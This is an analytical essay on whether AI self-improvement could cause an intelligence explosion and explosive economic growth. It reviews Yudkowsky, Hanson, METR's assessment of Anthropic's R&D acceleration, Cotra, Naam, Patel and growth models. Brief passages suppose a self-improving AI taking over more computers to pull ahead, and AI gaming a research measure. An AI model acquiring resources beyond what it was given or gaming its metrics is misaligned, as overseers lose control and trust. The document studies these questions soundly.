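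Diminishing returns alone therefore do not rule out an explosion, which depends on whether r stays above 1 for long enough. Thorstad has a stronger case on this point. High returns in the past do not guarantee high returns once the software is a thousand times better, and a single part that is hard to improve can limit the whole system. For example, if an algorithm spends a tenth of its running time on a step that nobody can speed up, it can never become more than ten times as fast.

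His argument from performance is weaker. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers concedes that his own argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled version of it. The formula avoids this problem by measuring A in research work, but a result about A is then only about research output, and intelligence in general may not rise with it.

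In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet doubted that intelligence can grow inside a single mind. He argued that it depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that most human problem-solving ability lies in civilisation rather than in individual brains. He thought a person with an exceptional brain who grew up without human culture would achieve very little. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang also sees self-improvement as something that whole civilisations do.

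Chalmers had already answered earlier critics who stressed embodiment and culture. He wrote that if intelligence needs these things, the builders of AI can supply them, for example by giving machines robotic bodies and surrounding them with other intelligent systems. Language models already absorb a great deal of culture from their training text, and many of them can work together. So Chollet's objection is stronger against a single isolated AI than against a large automated laboratory.

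Chollet also argued that science already improves itself by producing better tools for research, but has still progressed roughly linearly despite exponential growth in the resources it uses. That would make r in the formula very low for science as a whole. This is a good reason for caution, but r could be much higher for AI software, as it was for chips.

### Chain reactions and economies

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that past economic growth is a poor guide to self-improving AI, because people reinvested their discoveries in better tools and institutions but never in larger brains or faster neurons. He calls the main unknown the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking a system gains when it uses its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. He finds some evidence of high returns in human evolution. *Homo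 sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, which counts against steeply diminishing returns. However, he calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection also works very differently from a research programme, so gains that were easy for evolution may not be easy for researchers.

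Yudkowsky explains the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that appeared only after a delay. If the fast neutrons alone had reached the same factor of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not intend this as an argument by analogy, and the mathematics differs, since a reactor just above its threshold grows exponentially while software with r above 1 grows faster than that. But the example shows that the delay before each gain takes effect matters as much as the size of the gain. An AI that rewrites its own software might benefit within days, whereas one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years. Fermi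 had also calculated in advance when the reaction would start to sustain itself, and nobody understands AI well enough to make that calculation for self-improvement.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. If returns are low, even millions of artificial von Neumanns would achieve only slightly more than one would. If returns are moderate, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. If returns are high and arrive quickly, the first AI system to sustain its own improvement may pull far ahead of everyone else. It might do this first by rewriting its software or taking over more computers, and later by building new hardware.

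Yudkowsky attributes the middle view to Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. The two had debated the subject at length on a blog in 2008. In this economy-wide view, progress in AI draws on discoveries, tools and money from around the world, and no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of it. The world economy's doubling time could still fall to between a month and a year. Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff depends on a system being able to find within itself most of what it needs for its next improvement.

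The disagreement is therefore largely about where the inputs to each improvement come from. The calculation with R = A and a fixed stock of computers describes a local loop, so asking only whether r is above 1 assumes part of Yudkowsky's view.

A present-day AI company partly fits both pictures. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computers needed to train a leading AI system could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so one company could have a very large research workforce. But the company buys its chips from a worldwide industry. Cunningham and colleagues note that a similar loop can run within a single firm, as better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. A local takeoff is therefore easier to imagine in a company than in a single program. Hanson's view becomes more plausible the faster rivals can copy or rediscover each improvement.

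### Experiments, training runs and physical ceilings

The simple calculation treats research as pure thought, but AI researchers also test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Epoch AI warns that better software may not greatly reduce the computing power these experiments need. Suppose that research depends equally on thinking and on experiments, so that R = √(A × E), and that E, the amount of experimentation, stays fixed. In the first case of the table, the growth rate then becomes A^(0.3−0.5). Each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so self-improvement no longer runs away.

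If better software reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for thinking at the same rate, E rises in step with A and the original result returns. Forethought considers this possible. Researchers may also be able to learn more from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But small experiments would be much less useful if important ideas worked only in the largest models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Researchers can largely replace computing power in one version, but hardly at all in the version that allows for the need to experiment on models near the largest scale.

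Assuming a fixed stock of computers can also make the calculation too pessimistic. If computing power keeps growing, research effort grows with it, and progress can remain fast even when r is below 1. In the third case of the table, with r at 0.8, the software would eventually double four times for every doubling of computing power. This would be steady exponential growth rather than an explosion, and it would depend on chip factories and power stations, which AI software cannot speed up by itself.

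Training time is another delay that r leaves out. Developers may need months to train a new system, even if they find the ideas for it quickly. If every generation needed at least a month, only twelve could appear in a year, and progress could not reach infinity on any date. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each gain to shorten the next training run. For example, a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency could make the run three times shorter and leave a factor of ten for a more powerful system. Developers could also improve systems without retraining them from scratch. Training time would then delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though gains used to shorten runs could not also make the system more capable.

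Physical limits must eventually bring r down to zero, because once the software reaches them, no amount of research can improve it further. Some parts of the software may reach their limits early. For example, Cunningham and colleagues describe low-level code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so its efficiency can only double. They expect AI to help more with some parts of the work than with others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the parts AI helps less with become the bottleneck.

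Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that AI software as a whole has room for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, or roughly 20 to 53 doublings. In the first case of the table, software would be improving only about four times as fast as at the start after 20 doublings, and about forty times as fast after 53. Both figures assume that r stays at 1.2 until software reaches that limit, but r would probably fall well before then.

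## What measurements of AI research show

Theory cannot settle how strong the self-improvement loop is, so researchers have begun to measure it inside the companies that build AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the most detailed outside evidence so far. METR concluded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving them about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. This is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it does not show that the speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

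### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

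The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Steady exponential progress is roughly a straight line on such an index. METR therefore compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope between March 2024 and October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
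| Anthropic's models, main method | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 understates it. All the figures are for well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, warns that it is unclear how well they apply to more complex work.

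METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Taken literally, the 80% figure means that without help from AI, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 1.9 times.

Outsiders cannot check the guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz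 points out that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, so readers have to take this finding largely on trust.

However, METR does not seem to have set out to find this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a pace only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast.

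### What it takes to double the pace

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code leads to better models only if researchers use it to test good ideas, and those tests need computing power.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

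1. Models improve through more training compute and better software. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the labour, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or roughly four to nine times.
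3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary speed-up may be about ten times.

Cotra compares this to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way. Her figure is close to the speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report, which is about twelve times. But the estimate is very sensitive to the second step, because a much smaller speed-up would be enough if labour mattered more than experiments.

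The third step implies that AI must help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes AI's help will grow faster than the research gets harder, and a faster pace over one year does not establish this.

### A one-off speed-up or a loop

Suppose AI software has been doubling in efficiency every twelve months, and a new tool cuts the next doubling to six. If the tool is a one-off improvement and research gets no harder, the doubling after that also takes six months. If research gets harder, it might take 6.9 months. If each better model speeds up work on the next, it might take only 5.1. All three cases start with the same jump to twice the old pace, and the first two doublings together take 12, 12.9 or 11.1 months, so it is hard to distinguish the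 cases with a year of noisy data.

METR's estimate compares two straight lines, so it shows that the pace changed but not whether it is still rising. Other curves also fit the data. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart with a single jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. The jump coincides with the arrival of Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models. Training a larger model could cause such a jump, but a company cannot keep training larger models without more computing power.

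The data from public models alone would fit a one-time jump with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence against this, and that including the latest of them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The faster pace is therefore probably real, but part of it may come from a one-time jump.

New methods can also speed up AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared seven possible curves, from constant progress to exponential acceleration. It found acceleration on three of four measures and linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The invention of reasoning models could have sped up progress even if people had done all the research.

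To separate these cases, Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Evidence of it would be successive doublings that take less time while the number of researchers and the stock of computers stay the same. METR's result does not meet this test because the company did not hold its compute constant, although growth in training compute did not speed up enough to explain the acceleration.

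Shorter doubling times would not by themselves imply a date at which the curve reaches infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that reaching infinity by a finite date also requires the "generation time", the time taken by each pass around the loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. Generation time is therefore worth measuring separately from the size of each gain.

### The case that the loop is too weak

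Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, expects very rapid progress in AI but no explosion soon. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises his main reasons:

- Data from OpenAI indicate that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
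- Each gain in AI capability buys a smaller speed-up in research than the one before.
- Faster progress requires exponentially more computing power and money.
- There was no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

The last reason has not held up well. Naam published his essay on 27 September, less than six weeks before METR reported the acceleration, and he did not have access to Anthropic's internal data. He had warned that forecasters repeatedly underestimate AI and that he might do the same. The other reasons do not depend on the recent pace of progress. His point that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace is also the third step of Cotra's argument.

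Naam credits the model behind his chart of the loop's strength to Cunningham and colleagues, but their own estimate puts the loop much closer to sustaining itself. In their calibration, it would do so if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. The loop would therefore have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. If Naam measures strength in the same way, his range corresponds to a productivity gain of only 1.5% to 3% per point.

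The table shows how these percentages compound. Its last column covers about a year at the recent pace, which dprkay gives as 29 points a year on Anthropic's index.

| Gain in research productivity per point | After 10 points | After 29 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, the top of Naam's range | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 9%, the estimate of Cunningham and colleagues | 2.4 times | 12 times |
| 15%, their threshold | 4.0 times | 58 times |

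The twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff report is far above Naam's range but far below the threshold. This comparison is rough because it treats a point on Anthropic's index as equal to a point on the public one and assumes that the whole speed-up arrived within a year. If staff already had substantial help from AI a year ago, or overrate the help they have now, the gain per point is below 9%. The match with the 9% estimate does not independently confirm it, because both figures rely on what engineers say about their own work.

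Cunningham and colleagues also find ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining today but could become so in the near future. The strength of the loop can change as AI takes over more of the research, so a measured shortfall is weaker evidence against an explosion than Naam's argument implies.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas use a different argument to reach a sceptical conclusion in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (2026). As Smith reports, they accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They also estimate a model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

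Both trends can occur together. Suppose a company gains 15 points in one year for $3 billion and 29 points in the next for $12 billion. Its pace has almost doubled, but the price of a point has risen from $200 million to about $410 million. Most of the acceleration came from higher spending, and the company could not keep it up once spending stopped growing, but an observer who looked only at capability might mistake it for a self-feeding loop.

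Rising costs do not rule out a loop, since returns can stay above the threshold while research gets harder, as they did for chips. Revenue from better AI may also fund the next round of research, in which case higher costs would slow the loop without stopping it. To settle the question, Garicano and Imas would need to know how much of the spending goes to work that AI could soon do more cheaply, and how much to computing power that AI cannot replace.

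### Whether AI research is like mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He argues that AI can improve suddenly at work where it can check its answers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), which Smith quotes, he recalls that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel thinks AI research will follow the same path, because there too AI can check its results and practise thousands of times.

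*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open mathematical problem in quantum computing theory. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, and Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, has verified it. Results like this are strong evidence that AI can do more than routine research.

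Ideas are often easier to test in mathematics than in AI research. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid with little computation, whereas a new way of training a model may need a large experiment before anyone knows whether it works. A method that works in a small model can also fail in a large one. An AI mathematician can try thousands of ideas with little computation beyond what it uses to think of them, while an AI researcher has to compete for computers to run experiments.

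Patel attributes much of AI's success in mathematics to "low-hanging fruit", which AI reaches through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. This would explain a burst of discoveries better than lasting acceleration, since the easy ideas eventually run out. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes a case that fits this explanation. AI-assisted searches used a technique from 2006 to raise the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. Rank measures how rich a curve's rational solutions are, and mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

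On the other hand, problems that defeated experts for decades were hard for people, so AI may find many useful ideas that human researchers have missed. Early progress could be large even if it later slows.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested more directly how well AI chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so that differences in programming ability did not decide the result. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

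This result supports Patel on two of the most common objections, that AI lacks research judgement and that the need to run experiments will hold it back. If labour and experiments contribute equally to progress, a researcher who learns 2.3 times as much from the same computing power makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But eight tasks cannot show that the advantage carries over to the largest training runs, where experiments and mistakes are most expensive.

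### Patel's replies to objectors

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), one objector, Cindy Wu, argues that the comparison with mathematics obscures the hardest part of building general AI. Before AI can improve on a measure, somebody has to define one that captures real progress and that the AI cannot game. Wu thinks turning a vague goal into such a measure is most of the work.

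Patel replies that researchers already have several good measures. One is how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Others are how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that advances in AI tend to be useful beyond the task they were developed for. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also proved good at generating text and images.

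This reply is strong for methods that have already proved general, but people noticed those methods after they had succeeded. An automated laboratory has to choose improvements in advance, and it could spend a year raising scores that matter little. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" ones that matter to the economy. The narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones do not.

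Wu also objects that much of the progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel largely agrees. He paid for a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But most of the gains in data came from improved filtering and from text that models generated. AI researchers can do this work without being experts in other fields, so Patel thinks that automated researchers could do it too.

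His evidence is good for pre-training but weaker for the later stages of training, when companies also use examples and tests from specialists. If progress in medicine or law depends on such material, the loop can run only as fast as people outside the laboratory supply it.

A commenter, Jim, who uses AI at work every day, says he sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel accepts that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. For example, he says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos. He expects AI that is unusually good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting systems to be much more general. Because this forecast requires AI to excel only at AI research at first, Jim's experience is not evidence against it. His experience does mean that benchmark results in mathematics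 and programming are weak evidence of when AI will be able to do most other jobs.

### Measuring the loop directly

Benchmark scores alone will not settle these disputes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most benchmarks test software engineering rather than the choice of research ideas, and that it is unclear how well high scores translate into productivity at work. They want companies to track how researchers spend their time, how computing power is divided between uses, and how spending shifts from staff to computers. They also propose controlled trials that compare people with AI. Cunningham and colleagues would also track the growth of software efficiency inside each company and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

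A company could estimate the strength of the loop by giving some research teams its newest model and others an older one, with equal staff and computing budgets. Under Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the loop would sustain itself only if a model ten points better made a team about four times as productive. If it made the team only about 2.4 times as productive, the loop would be no stronger than they now estimate. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the productivity gain per point is still rising.

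## From faster AI research to faster economic growth

If AI makes AI researchers several times as productive, the gain at first stays inside a few companies. For the singularity to describe the wider economy, better AI also has to raise the output of farms, factories, hospitals and every other industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that it probably will, and that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. In economists' models, the answer depends mainly on how many tasks AI leaves to people and how much the rest of the economy depends on those tasks.

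### A century in a decade

The argument starts with what MacAskill and Moorhouse call AI research effort, the number of human researchers it would take to do the same research as all the world's AI systems. They estimated in early 2025 that a model of a given ability became about ten times cheaper to run each year, while the computing power for running models grew about 2.5 times. Together these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

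Fast growth in AI's contribution to research is easy to miss while that contribution is small. If AI does 1% as much research as people do and its contribution grows fivefold a year, the rate in the cautious scenario, total research effort rises by 4% in the first year, 19% in the second and 80% in the third, and more than triples in the fourth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade, allowing for duplicated work and ideas that get harder to find. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. In their cautious scenario, training runs stop growing and software does not improve itself in a loop, but research effort still grows ten-millionfold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

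This leaves a thousandfold margin, so the argument can hold even if the estimated pace of AI progress is far off. The argument is weaker on the physical side of research. The allowance for experiments and equipment is an assumption rather than an estimate, and adding researchers cannot shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. That would help most in fields where simulations are already reliable.

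The last step is an "industrial explosion". In the past, adding machines was of limited use without adding people to work with them. If robots can do nearly all skilled physical work, factories can build robots and more factories without that limit, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could double every few years or even months. They expect this growth to start gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. They also expect robots to get cheaper with mass production, as solar panels did. The price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold.

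Technological progress is not the same as economic growth, but growth rates give a sense of how fast a century of change in a decade would be. At 3% a year, world output grows about 19-fold in a century. To grow that much in a decade, it would have to grow by 34% a year. This is close to the 30% a year that Tom Davidson used to define "explosive growth" in a 2021 report. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) summarises his argument that AI could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas if it lets companies replace workers with capital. That loop sped up growth until birth rates fell. Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

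### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that slow fields need not hold back technology as a whole, because overall progress is an average. Even if medicine stood still, rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth of progress. Averaging is reasonable for counting discoveries, but not for services that need several inputs at once. A hospital with instant diagnoses and too few nurses can still treat only as many patients as its nurses can care for.

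Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch from one thing to another when relative prices change. An elasticity below one means that the two are poor substitutes. Suppose that half of output comes from automated tasks, whose productivity rises from 1 to x, and half from tasks that do not change. With an elasticity of 0.5,

output = 2x/(1 + x)

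Output starts at 1. When the automated half becomes ten times as productive, output rises to 1.8, and after a thousandfold gain it is just under 2. No further gain can take it past 2, because the unchanged half has become the bottleneck.

Anthropic's research figures follow a similar pattern, with eight times as much code but models that improve only about twice as fast. For x = 8, the formula gives 1.8. This match is only weak evidence for the formula, because lines of code are a poor measure of useful work and nobody knows whether coding was half of the job, as the formula assumes.

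For a share a of automated tasks and an elasticity s, the general formula is

output = [a·x^ρ + (1 − a)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/s

When s is 1, this becomes x^a. The table shows how much output rises when the automated tasks become a thousand times as productive.

| Elasticity of substitution | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 91 times |
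| 0.8 | 8 times | 219 times | 835 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 501 times | 933 times |
| 2 | 266 times | 816 times | 981 times |

A bottleneck that looks severe at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 is much weaker at 0.8. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. That range includes most of the outcomes between a small gain and an enormous one. The estimates also describe past machines and jobs, and AI may combine differently with the work that remains.

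The table's figures apply if workers and equipment stay in their current tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu let them move. If automated tasks become practically free, all workers and equipment can shift to the remaining tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, output then rises by a factor of 1/f², where f is the share of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply. That is a fourfold rise if half the tasks remain and a hundredfold rise if a tenth remain. A hundredfold rise within about 17 years would mean average growth of 30% a year.

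This result is probably too optimistic. It depends on an almost unlimited supply of AI labour, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computers in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers. It also depends on people being able to do the remaining jobs, and an accountant whose work disappears would need retraining to become a nurse.

### When automation leads to infinite output

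In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones use the same kind of production formula to ask when automation would cause a singularity. They call a growth explosion "Type I" if the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date, and "Type II" if output becomes infinite at a specific date, which is a finite-time singularity.

If machines can do every task in the production of goods, the result is Type I. Suppose a society invests 20% of its output and machines produce a quarter of their own value each year. Investment then adds 5% a year to the stock of machines, before wear and tear. When better technology doubles what each machine produces, investment adds 10% a year, and this rate keeps rising as technology improves.

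Automating research can lead to Type II, even if people keep some of the work. For an elasticity of one, the condition comes to

a + r·b > 1

where a is the automated share of goods production, b is the automated share of research and r is the returns to research. If AI does all the research but people still make all the goods, r has to be above 1, as in the software loop. If AI also makes goods, a lower r is enough, because the extra output pays for more machines and more AI researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. With fully automated research, an explosion would then require AI and other machines to do 68% of goods production. If both shares rise together, the threshold is about 76%.

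The original proof for partial automation contained an error, which the economist Philip Trammell found and corrected. The result still holds.

Whether automation can cause a growth explosion, however, depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is below one, partial automation cannot cause an explosion, because the scarce human work eventually limits growth. Aghion and colleagues show that the economy can instead grow steadily while automation approaches 100%. In their example, employers automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of about 2% a year. This may be why two centuries of automation have coincided with fairly steady growth for much of the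 twentieth century.

By the same arithmetic, growth of 30% a year would require employers to automate about 12% of the remaining tasks every year, and investment would have to keep up. The weak-link model therefore allows very fast growth for as long as automation is very fast.

Aghion and colleagues also consider an intelligence explosion that comes before any change in the economy. If physical tasks are essential to production, even unlimited intelligence may have only a modest direct effect on output. Computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the Second World War, but power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits further gains. Output would explode only if the superintelligence also found ways to make physical work vastly more productive. MacAskill and Moorhouse's robots would answer part of this objection by ending the shortage of manual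 workers, but physical limits on engines, materials and land would remain.

### The case for even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Besides the feedback between output and ideas, they make a simpler argument that requires no new ideas. If a company can buy an AI worker cheaply enough, the economy can add workers as fast as it can save money to pay for them.

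Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computing needed for an AI system equivalent to a human worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a guess at how much computation the human brain performs. At that price, a society that saves about 20% of its output, which is normal for rich countries, would grow by more than 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots. Cheaper chips and better software would lower the computing cost, and Erdil and Besiroglu expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years.

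A possible objection is that a billion AI workers, unlike additional human workers, would not need food or housing, so the existing human customers would need a reason to consume far more. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that bringing everyone up to the living standards of the richest people in their own country would multiply output many times without any new technology. This is a good answer for housing, medicine and travel, if land and materials allow it, but a weaker one for status and other people's attention, which AI cannot mass-produce.

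Governments could limit growth by restricting AI training or keeping people in certain jobs by law. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because it would have to last for decades across much of the world despite enormous rewards for abandoning it. They are also uncertain about shortages of land and energy, but object that critics often point to a bottleneck without estimating how much growth it would still allow. The objection is fair, since an economy that grew a hundredfold before hitting a limit would still be radically different. But supporters' estimates come from models that economists have tested only on growth of a few per cent a year, and Erdil and Besiroglu give this as a reason not to be confident in their own estimate.

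### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks for early signs of a singularity in American data. He argues that whether one happens depends on whether information can replace the other things an economy uses, such as labour, energy and materials. In his simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth is unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also soar, because the economy grows much faster than workers' share of it shrinks.

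Nordhaus first checked whether consumers shift their spending towards the goods that improve fastest. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, they did not. The categories whose prices fell most lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1% a year. He then applied six tests to the production side and counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

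| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above one) | An elasticity close to one, with too much uncertainty to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | A peak in the 1950s and much slower growth since 1970 | Negative |
| Capital earns a rising share of income | A rise of almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
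| The capital stock grows ever faster than output | A slow fall in capital relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a rising share of all capital | A rise, though the share of computers themselves had recently fallen | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Official figures hide rapid gains from information technology | No broad acceleration in the industries that use the technology | Negative |

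Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. This was a reasonable reading of the data, which end around 2015, several years before the large language models behind the current AI boom. His estimates that put it a century or more away are weaker, because he extended recent trends at a steady pace even though his own model predicts that the economy will speed up.

Nordhaus's model also differs from Good's. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus was testing whether steadily improving computers would gradually take over production, not what happens once AI does research. A commenter on the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* adds that the tests rely on a fairly small amount of short-term data.

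Nordhaus himself explains why the past may be a poor guide to the effects of full automation. When an airline reduces its cockpit crew from two pilots to one, output per pilot doubles. When a drone replaces the last pilot, output per pilot becomes infinite. Nearly every process in the economy still needs at least one person, so economists cannot learn much from existing data about what happens when a process needs no one.

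### Quiggin's knife-edge

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin 2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin approached a similar question from the demand side. He dismissed much of Kurzweil's book but took its argument from ever-cheaper computing seriously. After a thousandfold improvement over twenty years, computers might do mostly the same things at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would fade away. Or digital methods might take over more and more of the economy, and each part they took over would start to improve at the pace of computing. That had already happened in communications, where productivity growth jumped from 4% or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990.

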